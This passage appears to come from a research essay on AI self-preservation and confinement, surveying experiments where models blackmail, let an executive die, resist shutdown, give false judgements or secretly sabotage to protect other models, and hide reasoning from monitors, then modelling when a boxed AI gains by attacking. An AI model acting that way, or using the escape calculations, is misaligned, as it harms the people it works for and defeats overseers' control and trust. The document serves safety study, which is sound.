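| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run ended in a leak. The two conditions therefore caused the behaviour.

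The "replacement only" column bears most directly on the premise that survival serves an AI's goal. In that version, the new system had the same priorities and would do the job better, so a model whose only goal was to do the job well had a reason to accept replacement. Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed the executive anyway. Some models wrote that nobody could verify the new system's priorities, which is close to Omohundro's point that an agent is surer of its own commitment than of anyone else's. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical or cited ethical rules that did not exist. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed in this version but often did when its goal was at stake, which looks more like protecting the goal than itself.

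Claude Opus 4 also leaked designs under each of eight assigned goals, some of them direct opposites. This is a small-scale example of many goals leading to the same means. But the content of the goal greatly affected the rate of leaking, which ranged from 84 per cent when the goal was to promote individual autonomy to 2 per cent when it was to put ethical principles first.

In a more contrived version, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to emergency services. Ten models understood the scenario well enough to be included in the results. The share of runs in which they let him die ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 94 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

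These rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and left only a choice between harm and failure. They also placed the affair right beside the news of the replacement, which may have hinted that the model should use the affair. Anthropic knew of no real case of this behavior at the time. The threat was also only hours away. Anthropic mentions that a model might act against people who are not yet a threat, as the fifth premise of the hostile argument requires, but did not test this.

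### Behaviour in tests and in real use

In a further experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. It stated that the situation was real in 21.4 per cent of 500 runs, and it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of those. It stated that the situation was a test in 64.8 per cent of runs, and it blackmailed in 6.5 per cent of those. It gave no view in the rest.

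An AI that behaved well only when it suspected a test would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its choice, and the same train of thought could lead it both to call the situation real and to send the threat. Raising the question also seems to have reduced blackmail. The model blackmailed in about 19 per cent of the runs in which it gave a view, compared with 86 to 96 per cent in the versions without the question.

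This makes later, better results harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, Claude models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. But Haiku 4.5 often wrote that such scenarios were tests, and Anthropic did not trust the scenarios to show how it would act in a real emergency. A perfect score could therefore reflect better values or a better ability to recognize tests.

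Anthropic also looked for the cause in the follow-up, and now believes the behaviour came mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Later training consisted mostly of chat conversations and did too little to discourage misbehaviour by a model acting on its own. When researchers trained a model on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included reasoning about values, it fell to 3 per cent.

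A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked equally well. Because these examples were so unlike the test, the improvement is less likely to be a habit tied to one kind of scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of that problem. It had trained on situations close to the test and almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action.

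### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In a simpler experiment, researchers give a model a series of maths problems to solve and, partway through, warn it that asking for the next problem will shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses the most comprehensive study of this kind, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown and continued with the problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

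An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2 per cent of runs for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only after the researchers told it that the shutdown instruction outranked all others.

The experiments in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggest that the models were unsure which order came first. The team ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediate compliance as resistance, even a brief look around the computer. The model complied at once in:

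- 7 per cent of runs when the prompt did not mention shutdown in advance
- 84 per cent when the prompt told it to allow a shutdown
- 100 per cent when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths
- 100 per cent when the prompt added that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped
- 100 per cent when the shutdown came after it had handed in its answers.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. If these models had a strong drive to survive, the threat of being wiped should have revealed it. But Gemini may not have believed the threat. In a third of the runs in which it resisted without having been warned in advance, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

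A commenter on the post objected that the team had explained away the behaviour that matters. The commenter argued that a model that avoids shutdown because it has maths to finish is reasoning exactly as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and that developers cannot write a prompt against every harmful action such reasoning might lead to. A team member replied that this was only a narrow case, in which shutdown happened to block an assigned task, and was not evidence that training had given the model a general tendency to preserve itself.

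Omohundro's chess robot also has no such general tendency; its only goal is to finish its game. The experiments show real models following the same logic, but they also show that a clear order can outweigh it, as developers would want. They do not show whether the order would still outweigh it if a model put much more weight on its task.

Thorstad adds that nothing in the maths experiment would have caused serious harm, and that after the first clear instruction the problem was largely limited to one model. He thinks the results are far from showing that future AIs would resist shutdown when they were about to cause a catastrophe.

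### Ordinary work with a shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid both the drama of the blackmail tests and the ambiguity of the maths test. They gave ten models seven routine computing jobs, such as finishing an analysis before a machine went out of service. Each job had an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as interfering with the scheduled shutdown or taking another team's budget. Each model attempted eight versions of every job three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

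The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. Two of the eight versions permitted the shortcut, so some of the 86 runs may not have broken any rule. Telling a model that success was critical made little difference. Blocking the approved procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. An agent weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each option would also take the shortcut more often in that case, because it has less reason to follow the rules when doing so guarantees failure. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) cites a similar pattern in chess, where AI agents facing a very strong program cheated more often when told that they could not win by normal play.

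*Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini models on coding tasks in Google's own research software. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act as goal-directed agents. They rarely suspected a test, so the absence of unprompted scheming is more informative here than a good result in the blackmail scenario.

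### Advice about one's own replacement

A model could also protect itself without breaking any rule, by giving biased advice. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models for this in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, using 1,000 scenarios in which a new system scored slightly better than the one in use. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted self-preservation when a model advised keeping the current system while in that role but advised installing the new one when it was the replacement.

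Thirteen models did this in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4, with GPT-5.2 at 61.3 per cent. When playing the current system, models often invented drawbacks to switching that the scenario had not mentioned, but they dismissed the same drawbacks when playing the replacement.

Migliarini and colleagues treat this inconsistency as a failure of rationality, which it is if the model's only goal is to give the firm good advice. But favouring itself both times would be consistent for an AI that valued its own survival, or for one that treated its job as arguing for whichever side the prompt assigned it, as a lawyer does. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

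OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b showed the bias in 69.8 per cent of scenarios when set to reason briefly, but in 37.9 per cent when set to reason at length. This suggests that the bias did not come from careful calculation about survival, because more calculation should then have strengthened it.

### Fighting over food and territory

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed models in a simple grid world where agents need energy to stay alive. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Moving used two units and staying still used one. An agent could share its energy, or kill the other and take what it had. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

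OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in half of theirs. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. Masumori and Ikegami do not say how many trials they ran, but every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per model.

For comparison, the researchers added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's aggression without the sentence may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the model could equally have been continuing a grim survival story in one case and a friendly game in the other. If there were only six trials of each version, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8 per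 cent of the time.

A second test is evidence against a general survival instinct. Masumori and Ikegami told AI agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a strip of lethal poison. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of trials, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time.

Agents in the grid world attacked mainly to get energy, so that test is closer to the argument about taking resources than to the one about removing rivals. Payne (2026) studies rivalry more directly in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and at the same time secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

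No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Fearon's argument implies that two rational sides facing a costly war should look for a settlement, but the models did not reach one.

Payne compared games with a deadline and games without one. Against the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75 per cent of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 seemed passive in open-ended games, but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose at the deadline. An agent that expects to lose everything soon has the same reason to gamble. But the two sets of games also used different crises, so the deadline may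 not explain the whole difference.

No human players took part in the tournament, so it cannot show that the models were more warlike than people would have been in the same game. Each game also had a winner, which gave the models a reason to compete that a real leader might not have. Neither experiment gave the models a way to prevent every future challenge, which goes much further than defeating one opponent in one crisis.

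### Models that protect other models

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that some models protected another model's values against their instructions, which they would have little reason to do if AIs treated one another mainly as rivals. The study used 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. Other models then had to judge whether it had followed the order, and the correct answer was always no.

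The researchers changed only how the answer would be used. In one version, a truthful "no" would help train future models not to refuse in this way, and Claude Mythos Preview gave the false answer in 85.6 per cent of 90 judgements. That rate was 16.7 per cent when the false answer was the one that would discourage refusals, and 27.8 per cent when the prompt stated no consequence. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false answer in 74.4 per cent of judgements in the first version and 3.3 per cent in the second.

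Part of the effect came from a vague question. When the question strictly defined following an order, Mythos Preview's rate in the first version fell to 6.7 per cent, and it mostly declined to give a proper answer. But some Claude models still gave false answers when they had an explicit option to decline. Models from other companies gave false answers much less often in the first version, with rates between 1.1 and 14.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. These lower rates do not show that they are more reliable judges in general, because the researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to consider important.

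In a second scenario, a fictional laboratory planned to alter how a model in training represented its own inner states, and the model being tested had already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Among 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 did anything in secret, and only once. Many of the others interfered but told the team. In 12 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those runs and in 4 of the other 8. Suspecting a test therefore did not restrain Gemini 3.1 Pro the way it seemed to restrain Claude Opus 4.

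In both scenarios, the models gave ethical motives for acting against the people in charge. This fits the earlier point that an AI with friendly goals might resist its operators. It also gives some support to Bengio and colleagues' worry that AIs with shared values might side with one another against people.

### Cooperation with a twin

When two AIs run the same program, the case for cooperating depends on whether each treats the other's choice as linked to its own. An August 2026 experiment shows that training can change whether a model does this. Researchers had Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself that had read the same prompt. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

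The training compared 16 answers at a time and scored each by its average result against the other 15. If eight cooperate and eight betray, a cooperating answer meets seven cooperators and eight betrayers and averages −0.07, while a betraying answer meets eight cooperators and seven betrayers and averages 1.07. Training strengthens the answers that score above average, so repeating this pushes the model towards betrayal, even though the copies would all do better if they all cooperated.

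Before training, Kimi answered "yes" in 0 of 20 trials when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in such a game. After training, it answered "yes" in 18 of 20. It also became 3.4 times as likely to say that the correct theory is causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice brings about. But whether Kimi expressed the new view depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose members often favour cooperating in this game, recommends irrational behaviour there, it answered "yes" in 0 of 20 trials both before and after training.

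This result comes from one model in a very artificial setting, and companies are unlikely to train a product on exactly this game. Still, Kimi's answers about what is rational came to match what its training had rewarded. A model's answer about whether cooperation is rational is therefore poor evidence for either argument.

Models also differ in how they play. Payne describes an earlier set of repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments with nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them, and Claude adapted to its opponent.

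### Goals, role-play or conflicting instructions

Conflicting instructions explain most of the shutdown results, since resistance largely disappeared once the models were told which instruction took priority. They explain less of the blackmail. When Anthropic added direct orders not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to endanger anyone, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 37 per cent of runs, down from 96 per cent without those orders.

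Role-play could account for some of the rest. Language models are trained on many stories about machines that resist being shut down, and an office affair discovered hours before a shutdown resembles the plot of one. In *Teaching Claude why*, training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs cut a model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of this material resembled the test. That suggests that what a model has learned about how AIs behave influences what it does. Even if the model is playing a role, though, it still sends the threat. Role-play also does not easily explain why Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it said the situation was real, unless that statement was part of the role.

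The judging experiment gives the best evidence that the models have goals, because the records and the question stayed the same and only the consequences changed. Claude models gave whichever answer led to the result they seemed to prefer. They protected a habit of refusing unethical orders, not their own survival or power. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* likewise attributes self-protective behaviour in current systems to models pursuing goals when they have tools and understand their situation, not to a survival instinct. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as a conditional claim, which fits these results because they depend heavily on the task, the wording and the options available.

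How operators should respond depends on why a model behaves this way. Clearer prompts can fix confusion about priorities, and better training material may change the character a model plays. A model that misreports its work to protect something it values is harder to deal with, because its operators may be relying on those reports to learn what it values.

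## What confinement can and cannot secure

Operators who cannot trust a model's reports can still limit what it can do. Confinement works whatever the AI's goals are, so it can protect people even if they have misjudged the AI. But it also changes what the AI stands to gain by cooperating, sometimes in ways that make an attack more attractive.

### How a box changes the AI's calculation

Saklakov mentions two ways to ensure that an AI would lose by attacking: aligning it or constraining it enough. The figures below show how much constraint is enough. They again assume that an attack can fail, and that the operators then switch the AI off for good.

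Confining an AI lowers the chance that an attack by it would succeed and means it must give up more to attempt one. Both changes favour cooperation. But people usually confine an AI because they have doubts about it, so they may also be quicker to switch it off. A confined AI can also do less for its goal at each step, so it gains less from cooperating and would gain more from getting free.

In the earlier example, γ is 0.99, the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per step, and the AI attacks only if its chance of success is above 51 per cent. Suppose a box halves the AI's reward per step, and its nervous operators double the chance of shutdown. The value of cooperating falls from 50.25 to 16.8. Winning is still worth 99, because a freed AI would earn its full 1 unit per step again, so the AI now attacks if its chance of success is above 17 per cent.

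| | Chance of success outside the box | Chance of success inside | Best choice outside (needs 51%) | Best choice inside (needs 17%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 5% | Almost 0% | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Stronger AI, sound box | 60% | 5% | Attack | Cooperate |
| Stronger AI, leaky box | 40% | 20% | Cooperate | Attack |
| Very strong AI | 99% | 90% | Attack | Attack |

The third row shows that a bad box can be worse than none. This box halves an attack's chance of success, but the chance needed to make attacking worthwhile falls to a third of what it was, so an AI that would have cooperated outside the box attacks from inside it.

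Confinement deters weak systems mainly by lowering their chance of success, because even a large gain from freedom does not justify an attack that has almost no chance of succeeding. It hardly lowers the chances of very strong systems, which could also do far more with the outside world, so the gain from freedom matters most in their decision to attack. Confinement therefore works best on weak systems, which would be the least dangerous without it.

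Operators can influence the result somewhat. If an attack took 5 units off the AI's payoff whether or not it worked, the AI would need a 22 per cent chance of success before attacking, instead of 17, and the AI in the third row would cooperate. Better treatment inside the box would have a much larger effect. If the AI earned 0.9 units per step and faced only a 0.1 per cent chance of shutdown while it behaved well, it would need an 83 per cent chance of success. Paying an AI or trading with it has a similar effect. The very strong AI in the last row would still attack.

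### What good conduct in a box proves

If an AI has behaved well in its box for months, its operators will want to know whether it has friendly goals or is waiting for a better opportunity. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let *F* be the probability, before any observation, that the AI is friendly. Let *g*<sub>F</sub> be the chance that a friendly AI behaves well, and *g*<sub>U</sub> the chance that an unfriendly one does. After the AI has behaved well, the probability that it is friendly is

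$$\frac{F\,g_F}{F\,g_F + (1-F)\,g_U}$$

Suppose the operators initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI is friendly. Suppose also that a friendly AI behaves well 99 per cent of the time, because it sometimes makes mistakes, and that an unfriendly AI that calculates its interests behaves well 95 per cent of the time. Good behaviour then raises the probability that the AI is friendly to 51 per cent. If the unfriendly AI behaved well only half the time, good behaviour would raise it to 66 per cent.

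Bad behaviour is much stronger evidence than good behaviour. It lowers the probability that the AI is friendly from 50 to 17 per cent in the first case, and to 2 per cent in the second. Confinement therefore makes it far easier to detect that an AI is unfriendly than to confirm that it is friendly.

Running more tests may not help, because an AI that has decided to wait will behave well in every test for the same reason. If 95 per cent of unfriendly AIs hide their goals consistently and 99 per cent of friendly ones behave well consistently, passing 100 tests is no more evidence of friendliness than passing one, and the probability that the AI is friendly stays at 51 per cent. If each result were independent of the others, passing 100 tests would raise that probability to about 98 per cent, even with the first set of figures.

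The box also weakens the evidence. An unfriendly AI behaves well in a secure box because an attack would fail, so the more secure the box, the closer *g*<sub>U</sub> gets to 100 per cent. At 100 per cent, the operators can learn nothing about the AI's goals from its good conduct. To learn more, they would have to put the AI in situations where an unfriendly one would expect to gain by misbehaving and would not suspect a test. The second condition matters because an AI may behave differently if it suspects a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less often when it thought it was being tested.

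The same problem arose in a 2026 dispute over a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, someone who ran the test five times would have had about a 31 per cent chance of seeing no such behaviour.

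Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models knowing they were being tested. In terms of the formula, they disagree about *g*<sub>U</sub>. The better results are reassuring if they came from training, but mean very little if they came from awareness of the test.

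In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes the same difficulty across the industry. She writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment benchmark scores, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to score well.

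### A box that lets information out

The most secure box would let nothing out. David Chalmers' *"The Singularity"* considers locking an AI in a virtual world that it could not leave. People could use the AI only if some information came out, and then the box would no longer be leakproof. An AI able to communicate could also work out how human minds operate, even from inside its virtual world, and persuade someone to release it.

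Operators can limit how much a confined AI is able to communicate, but this reduces its benefits as well as its risks. An AI that may answer one question with yes or no can steer them towards only two courses of action. With 20 such answers it can choose among about a million combinations, and with a few pages of text it can choose among vastly more. But a single yes or no is rarely useful enough to justify building a superintelligence, and a cure for a disease takes many pages to describe.

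Some answers are safer than others because people can check them without trusting whoever produced them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, recounts that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and the check works just as well if the author is hostile. Nobody has a comparable check for advice on how to run an economy, and an AI whose advice was true and useful could still choose which truths to mention.

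In *The Singularity*, Chalmers thinks that a superintelligence that wanted to escape from a virtual world almost certainly would. He still recommends confining the first systems at and somewhat above human level to virtual worlds, and building good values into those systems. This fits the calculation above, in which confinement works only while the AI's chance of escaping is small.

### The proof that containment is incomputable

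Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that containment is mathematically impossible in principle. This looks like a much stronger result. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021.

They define a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy has to be able to predict harm. Their proof that no general method can do this has five steps:

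1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input and always works out correctly, in a finite time, whether running the program will harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* with an input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. *T* harms nobody while it runs, because it has no connection to the outside world. The new program is therefore harmful if *T* finishes and harmless if *T* runs forever.
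4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* ever finishes.
5. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can work this out for every program and input. So Harm cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a single procedure that works for every program. It leaves open whether people could show that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that prints one word and stops will clearly finish, even though no general test can determine whether any given program will.

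Alfonseca and colleagues use the "busy beaver" to show how hard the problem is, but the example now also shows that a problem with no general solution can be solved in particular cases. Among all programs of a given size that eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When the paper appeared, there were about 40 five-state programs that mathematicians believed would never stop, but they could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge dealt with the programs individually or in groups and settled every remaining case of that size with a computer-checked proof.

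This should not make anyone confident about superintelligence. Five-state programs are tiny, and mathematicians still don't know the answer for six states. A modern AI has billions of adjustable numbers and takes its input from a complicated world, so proving it safe might be possible in principle but infeasible in practice. Saklakov suggests that verifying that an AI has no incentive to attack might be at least as hard as finding the best plan for an agent that sees only part of its situation. Nobody knows a fast general method for that problem, even in simplified models. This is also a result about the worst case, and a system designed to be easy to check need not be a worst case.

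The definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires a strategy that blocks every harmful action *and* allows every harmless one. Operators who accept false alarms don't need the second condition. They could refuse to run any action they had not proved safe. This would block every harmful action, along with many harmless ones, provided that their proofs correctly described the outside world. At the extreme, they could prevent the AI from acting at all. The proof itself relies on this being safe, since its third step treats a computation cut off from the world as harmless.

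Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify some software, such as train scheduling programs, by restricting what it can do and what inputs it receives. But they argue that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This is Chalmers's dilemma again, and it concerns whether a contained AI would be useful more than whether anyone could contain it. They also acknowledge that people use phones every day without proof that a phone cannot start a disaster. They doubt that such practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but agree that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

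### Safety that depends on limited ability

No company has proved that its models are safe. Companies instead offer arguments whose parts differ in strength. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all contexts without anyone knowing. If the models were misaligned, but the misalignment was known or appeared only in some contexts, the report judges that Anthropic's safeguards would be "likely" to prevent a catastrophe. They would be only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment was unknown and present in all contexts, which is the case that most resembles the hostile argument.

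METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's case was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a rise in risk. Evidence missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

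The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Still, their reasoning matters more here than their verdict. They described something like the first row of the table, in which an AI cooperates, or at least does no great harm, because it would probably fail if it tried anything else. That protection disappears as models improve, even if their goals and confinement stay the same.

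Models are improving quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure. This is a problem for anyone relying on confinement, because operators must measure what an AI can do to tell which row of the table it belongs in. Anthropic acknowledges similar limits to its own argument, since its models might have more hidden ability than it believes and their abilities might change suddenly with scale.

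### Keeping models inside the company

Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI think the problem already exists. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills, a reporter at the news site Axios, about unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and that were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story to mislead the people monitoring them. The accounts are anonymous and outsiders cannot check them against test results, but they are hard to dismiss when so many people describe the same problem.

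Some of the staff want to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only inside the companies, while others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Keeping a model internal has advantages. Fewer people can misuse it, the company can watch everything it does, and it is easier to switch off because nobody outside depends on it. But an internal model may not be boxed, since it may write the company's code, run experiments and help to train its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of criticisms in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, says that Claude now leads 26 per cent of AI development tasks. A model that does that much of the work has many more affordances, in Bengio and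 colleagues' sense, than one that only exchanges text with an operator through a terminal. It may also have more influence over its own future than a public chatbot does.

Calvin also objects that one of Anthropic's two safety frameworks contains no binding rules on internal use. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when nobody knows which rules will matter, but it leaves outsiders with little to check, and internal use is the hardest part for them to see.

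Confinement can also fail because someone sets it up incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests, so the models could reach the open internet without having to break out.

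These incidents suggest that doubt about what is real may not always make an AI more careful. An AI that fears it is being secretly tested has a reason to hold back, but a model told to break into computers in a simulation has a reason to go ahead, because it has been assured that nobody will get hurt. A model can do real damage whether the cause is a faulty set-up or misaligned goals. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic told Congress that such incidents reflected the set-up more than the goals, and later retreated from that position.

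The failures were also hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and missed a group of tests that also had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This review found no further cases as serious as the four. That is useful evidence, but Claude was reviewing related models, and some Claude models have given false judgements to protect another model's values.

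*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a more deliberate case, in which OpenAI's agents communicated and worked together before a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been running in an internal environment that was supposed to be secure. Calculations that treat a boxed AI as a single prisoner leave out the possibility that several agents could do together what none could do alone.

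### Confinement as one layer

Confinement is still worthwhile despite these limits. If a box fails after a year, people are usually no worse off than if they had released the AI at the start, and they have had a year to study it. The exceptions are a box so leaky and unpleasant that it provokes an attack, as in the third row of the table, and one that makes its operators overconfident. Because of what it learned from Claude Mythos 5, the UK institute no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests.

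A box also gives other safeguards time to work. Operators can combine it with human monitoring and a tripwire, which shuts the AI down automatically if it does something dangerous. If each of the three fails 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three fail together only once in 1,000 attempts. But a very capable AI might defeat all of them, in which case their failures would not be independent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI is that capable, the risk that everything fails is at least 5 per cent, however many similar layers the operators add. To reduce the risk further, they need a different kind of safeguard, such as giving the AI goals that don't make it want to escape.

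Other developers limit how long confinement can delay the risk. A commenter on the summary of Chalmers's article said that if one group can build a superintelligence and confine it, others are probably close to building one too. Sooner or later some government or company will decide that its own AI is loyal and release it to gain an advantage. Suppose ten groups each have a 95 per cent chance each year of keeping their AI confined. The chance that all ten succeed is about 60 per cent for one year and 8 per cent for five.

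Those years are valuable only if people use them for work that confinement cannot do, such as repairing weaknesses that early systems reveal, learning to read an AI's goals directly instead of inferring them from its behavior, and agreeing with competitors on when a system is safe to release. Stronger confinement would help with the first task by keeping mistakes small. For the second, researchers need methods that still work on an AI that has every reason to behave well while they are watching.
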